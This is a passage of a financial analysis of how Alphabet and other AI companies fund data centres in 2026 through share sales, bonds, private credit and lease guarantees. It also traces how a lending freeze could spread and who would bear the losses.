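The rest was permission to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually at market prices. Alphabet had sold none by the end of June, so these shares probably account for most of the $12.4 billion it sold in the third quarter. It said it would use this money mainly to pay the tax due when employees receive shares, which leaves more of its other cash for data centres.

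Alphabet also sold $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter. ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier. The dollar bonds it sold early in 2026 last 15 years on average and pay 4.8% interest. Alphabet will have replaced the chips they helped to buy, perhaps twice, before many of these bonds fall due. One of its sterling bonds doesn't fall due until 2126.

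Alphabet's debt is still light for a company of its size. In 2025 S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step below the top grade, and Moody's rated it Aa2, two steps below, though the company has done most of its borrowing since then. In the second quarter of 2026 its interest expense was $1.3 billion, slightly less than the interest it earned on its savings.

### What new shares and new debt mean for shareholders

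Suppose a company with 100 shares worth $10 each needs $100 for a data centre. It can sell ten new shares at $10, or borrow the money and repay $105 a year later. The table shows the value of each original share if the centre turns out to be worth $200 or only $40.

| How the company pays | Centre worth $200 | Centre worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | $10.91 | $9.45 |
| Loan | $10.95 | $9.35 |

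New shareholders take part of any gain or loss. With a loan, the original shareholders keep the whole gain after interest but bear the whole loss. The difference is small here because the company is worth ten times as much as the project.

It is much larger for a company that has only $20 of its own and borrows the same $100. If the centre is worth $200, the owners end up with $115, almost six times what they started with. If it is worth $40, they lose everything and the lender gets back $60 of the $105 it is owed. A neocloud works roughly this way, which is why its owners may be keener on the borrowing than its lenders should be.

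Alphabet's share sales have diluted its existing shareholders very little. The ordinary shares it sold in June, including Berkshire's, added about 0.7% to the total. Selling the whole $40 billion at $280 a share would add another 1.2%. The end of buybacks affects the share count about as much, since Alphabet bought back 164 million shares, over 1% of the total, in the first half of 2025.

The June sale was also well timed for existing shareholders. Alphabet sold its Class A shares at about $355. At the closing price on 29 October, it would have needed to sell a quarter more shares to raise the same amount. By then, the investors who bought in June were down 20%.

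### Why the shares fell in July and October

The July results are clearer evidence that Alphabet's capex worried investors. Capital Brief (2026) reports that nearly every line of the income statement beat expectations. The shares still fell 7%, and the selling accelerated after Ashkenazi raised the spending forecast.

Investors had several complaints about Alphabet in October. Its Class A shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), and the company lost about $500 billion of market value.

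- **Capex.** Alphabet kept its 2026 forecast, and its third-quarter capex was $3.7 billion below what analysts expected. The spending itself was therefore no surprise, but the cash flow was. Analysts had expected free cash flow of $2.7 billion, ServerNews reports. Their forecasts imply about $58 billion of cash from operations, over $15 billion more than Alphabet got. Jeremy Saltsburg of Check Capital said the prospect of $300 billion of capex could frighten the market now that free cash flow was negative.
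- **Search.** Its revenue was $1.6 billion below forecasts, and Alphabet's operating profit was $2.6 billion below. Before the results, investors valued Alphabet at about 25 times its yearly operating profit. If the $2.6 billion shortfall recurred every quarter, the same multiple would justify a fall of about $260 billion, roughly half of what happened.
- **The paper loss.** 정 (2026), in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*, attributes the $8.7 billion loss to Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Even without the loss, earnings were $2.67 a share against the $3.02 analysts expected.

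The paper loss was probably the least important of these. It was less than a tenth of the $99 billion gain Alphabet had recorded on its shareholdings in the second quarter, and the shares had fallen in July despite that gain. Luke Lango, the analyst who had called the loss "accounting noise", thought investors were really objecting to Alphabet paying with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. According to Gerut, he described it as "a 'how do we pay for it' problem".

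The shares have been volatile since then. They recovered to about $300 in November (*Alphabet Aktie*, 2026), then fell as low as $238.05 before regaining about 15% by 1 December (*Alphabet-Aktie +15%*, 2026). That put them at about $274, more than a fifth below the June sale price. On 2 December the Class C shares lost 2.7%, which dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed to renewed concern about high AI investment. Technology shares fell again two days later.

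### Weaker borrowers

Alphabet can borrow far more cheaply than most companies building data centres. Some of its notes have a floating interest rate 0.52 percentage points above a standard market rate. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that AI companies pay private credit funds about 6.2 points above such a rate. On a $1 billion loan, the difference is about $57 million a year.

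Private credit funds raise money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers and lend it directly to companies. The BIS puts their outstanding loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion, up from almost nothing, or nearly 8% of all private credit lending. That figure includes loans to cloud and data companies, so not all of it paid for AI data centres. Shontell notes that the borrowers are often neoclouds or special purpose vehicles (companies set up to own a single project).

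Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI companies paid almost the same interest as other private credit borrowers, even though stock investors expected them to earn exceptional profits. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. The loans and the shares could also both be priced correctly, because shareholders will pay for a small chance of an enormous profit, while lenders get only their interest however well the company does.

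Hyperscalers are borrowing heavily too. By October, five of them had reportedly sold $229 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The combined free cash flow of the four largest fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Wood's report gave a forecast of negative $13 billion for the third.

Credit spreads, the extra interest a company pays above what the government pays, had risen by only 13 to 16 basis points for Amazon, Google and Meta since early June. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the increase added at most $46 million a year to the cost of Alphabet's third-quarter notes, which is about what Alphabet makes in operating profit in two and a half hours. Wood is right to watch spreads, but in October they showed that lenders were still willing to lend and had become only slightly more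 cautious.

A general rise in interest rates would hurt the weaker companies sooner. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reports that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December. If all $200 billion of private loans had floating rates, that increase would cost the borrowers $500 million a year. Nearly all of Alphabet's notes have fixed rates, so mainly its new borrowing would become more expensive.

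Leases add obligations that don't yet appear as debt. In February Moody's counted $662 billion of data-centre leases that five hyperscalers had signed but not yet started, up from $152 billion at the end of 2023. Alphabet's leases of this kind grew from $85.2 billion at the end of June to $130.5 billion three months later. Another BIS publication, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, uses the term "shadow borrowing" for arrangements that keep such obligations off balance sheets.

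### How a funding stop would spread

Suppose private credit funds become worried about AI and stop making new loans. The trouble could reach the hyperscalers in this order.

1. A neocloud can't renew its loan or borrow enough to finish a data centre. It stops paying for chips and defaults.
2. Its lenders take over the machines and rent them out for whatever they can get. Chip rents fall, and customers of Google Cloud ask for lower prices when they renew.
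3. Investors become less willing to finance AI labs. Labs that are short of cash cancel the contracts they can leave and try to renegotiate the others.
4. Hyperscalers lose revenue, record losses on their stakes in the labs and have to pay on any guarantees they gave. They cut their orders for the following year.
5. Chipmakers earn less and stop helping their customers to pay. The remaining neoclouds and labs then find it even harder to raise money.

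Trouble could also start with the labs. Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 listing price in late November, within days of the record sale. On 30 November they rose 11% to $102. Anthropic keeps the money it raised at the listing, but a lasting fall would make it more expensive to raise money through its next share sale.

Poor disclosure could turn one default into a wider halt in lending, because lenders who can't tell which companies are affected may avoid all of them. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that the terms of circular deals are often unclear and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. The BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, expects a larger boom to bring a deeper bust, because companies competing for a few dominant positions commit too much too early.

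Private credit should slow the process down. Most of the funds lock in their investors' money for the life of their loans, so they don't face the sudden withdrawals that can destroy a bank. Their loans to AI companies last 4.7 years on average, so only some fall due in any one year. A well-funded company like Alphabet could also profit by renting or buying outside capacity for much less after a few neoclouds had failed.

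### Who bears the loss

| What goes wrong | Who loses first | Who may lose next |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's own data centres earn too little | Alphabet's shareholders | Its bondholders, but only if the rest of the business collapsed too |
| A neocloud or special purpose vehicle defaults | Its owners | Private credit funds and other lenders, or a company that guaranteed the payments |
| An AI lab can't pay its bills | The lab's shareholders, including Alphabet and Amazon | Cloud companies and other suppliers the lab owes |
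| Hyperscalers cut their orders | Chipmakers and equipment suppliers | The suppliers' own lenders and subcontractors |

The average private credit fund could absorb heavy defaults by AI-related companies, which receive about 5% of its lending. If half of those loans defaulted and the fund recovered half the money, it would lose 1.25% of its portfolio. But only about a fifth of funds make such loans. If the 5% average includes the funds that make none, the others have about a quarter of their loans in AI and would lose around 6% in the same scenario.

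Alphabet's guarantees move some of this risk from lenders to its own shareholders. Suppose a neocloud rents a data centre for $150 million a year, Google guarantees the rent, and the neocloud fails. Google then covers the rent, so the owner's lenders still get their money. According to Alphabet's filing, Google can take over the lease and use the building itself or sublet it. If it sublets for only $90 million a year, it loses $60 million a year.

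These guarantees rose from $51.4 billion at the end of June to $98.5 billion at the end of September. If Alphabet had to pay the full September amount and recovered nothing, the cost would equal about seven months of its operating profit. But whatever forced it to pay would probably also reduce that profit. Alphabet warns in the filing that it could end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

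Suppliers with long contracts are safer than those that depend on new orders. If Alphabet kept paying for chips it no longer needed, its shareholders would bear the loss instead of the chipmaker. At the end of June, Alphabet had $200.7 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations due within a year. Suppliers had also delivered or built $29.1 billion of property and equipment that Alphabet hadn't yet paid for.

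### Why Alphabet could survive if Wood is right

Alphabet could keep going for some time if investors stopped lending to it. Its operations bring in $180 billion a year, which would cover most of the commitments due within a year, and some of those payments already count as operating costs. At the end of June it also held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, though much of this probably isn't a safe reserve. Its securities holdings grew by $90 billion in six months, but it bought only about $10 billion more than it sold, so most of the increase probably came from shareholdings such as SpaceX, which would lose value in an AI slump.

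Alphabet could easily pay the interest on its debt even in a severe slump. At 5%, interest on $125.1 billion of debt would be about $6 billion a year. If Google Cloud's operating profit fell to zero, the rest of the company would still earn about $118 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

Alphabet could therefore stay healthy even if Wood is right. Analysts expect the four largest hyperscalers to spend about $1.7 trillion in 2026 and 2027 together. If they never recovered 40% of that, they would lose almost $700 billion, not counting losses at neoclouds, labs and their lenders. Alphabet would lose about $200 billion if it spends $500 billion over the two years. Its shareholders would lose the equivalent of 15 months' operating profit, but its bondholders would almost certainly get their money back.

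The main weakness in this estimate is that it assumes advertising revenue won't fall. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended. Companies often cut advertising when the economy slows, so Alphabet's largest source of cash could shrink just when the company needed the money to cover losses on its data centres.
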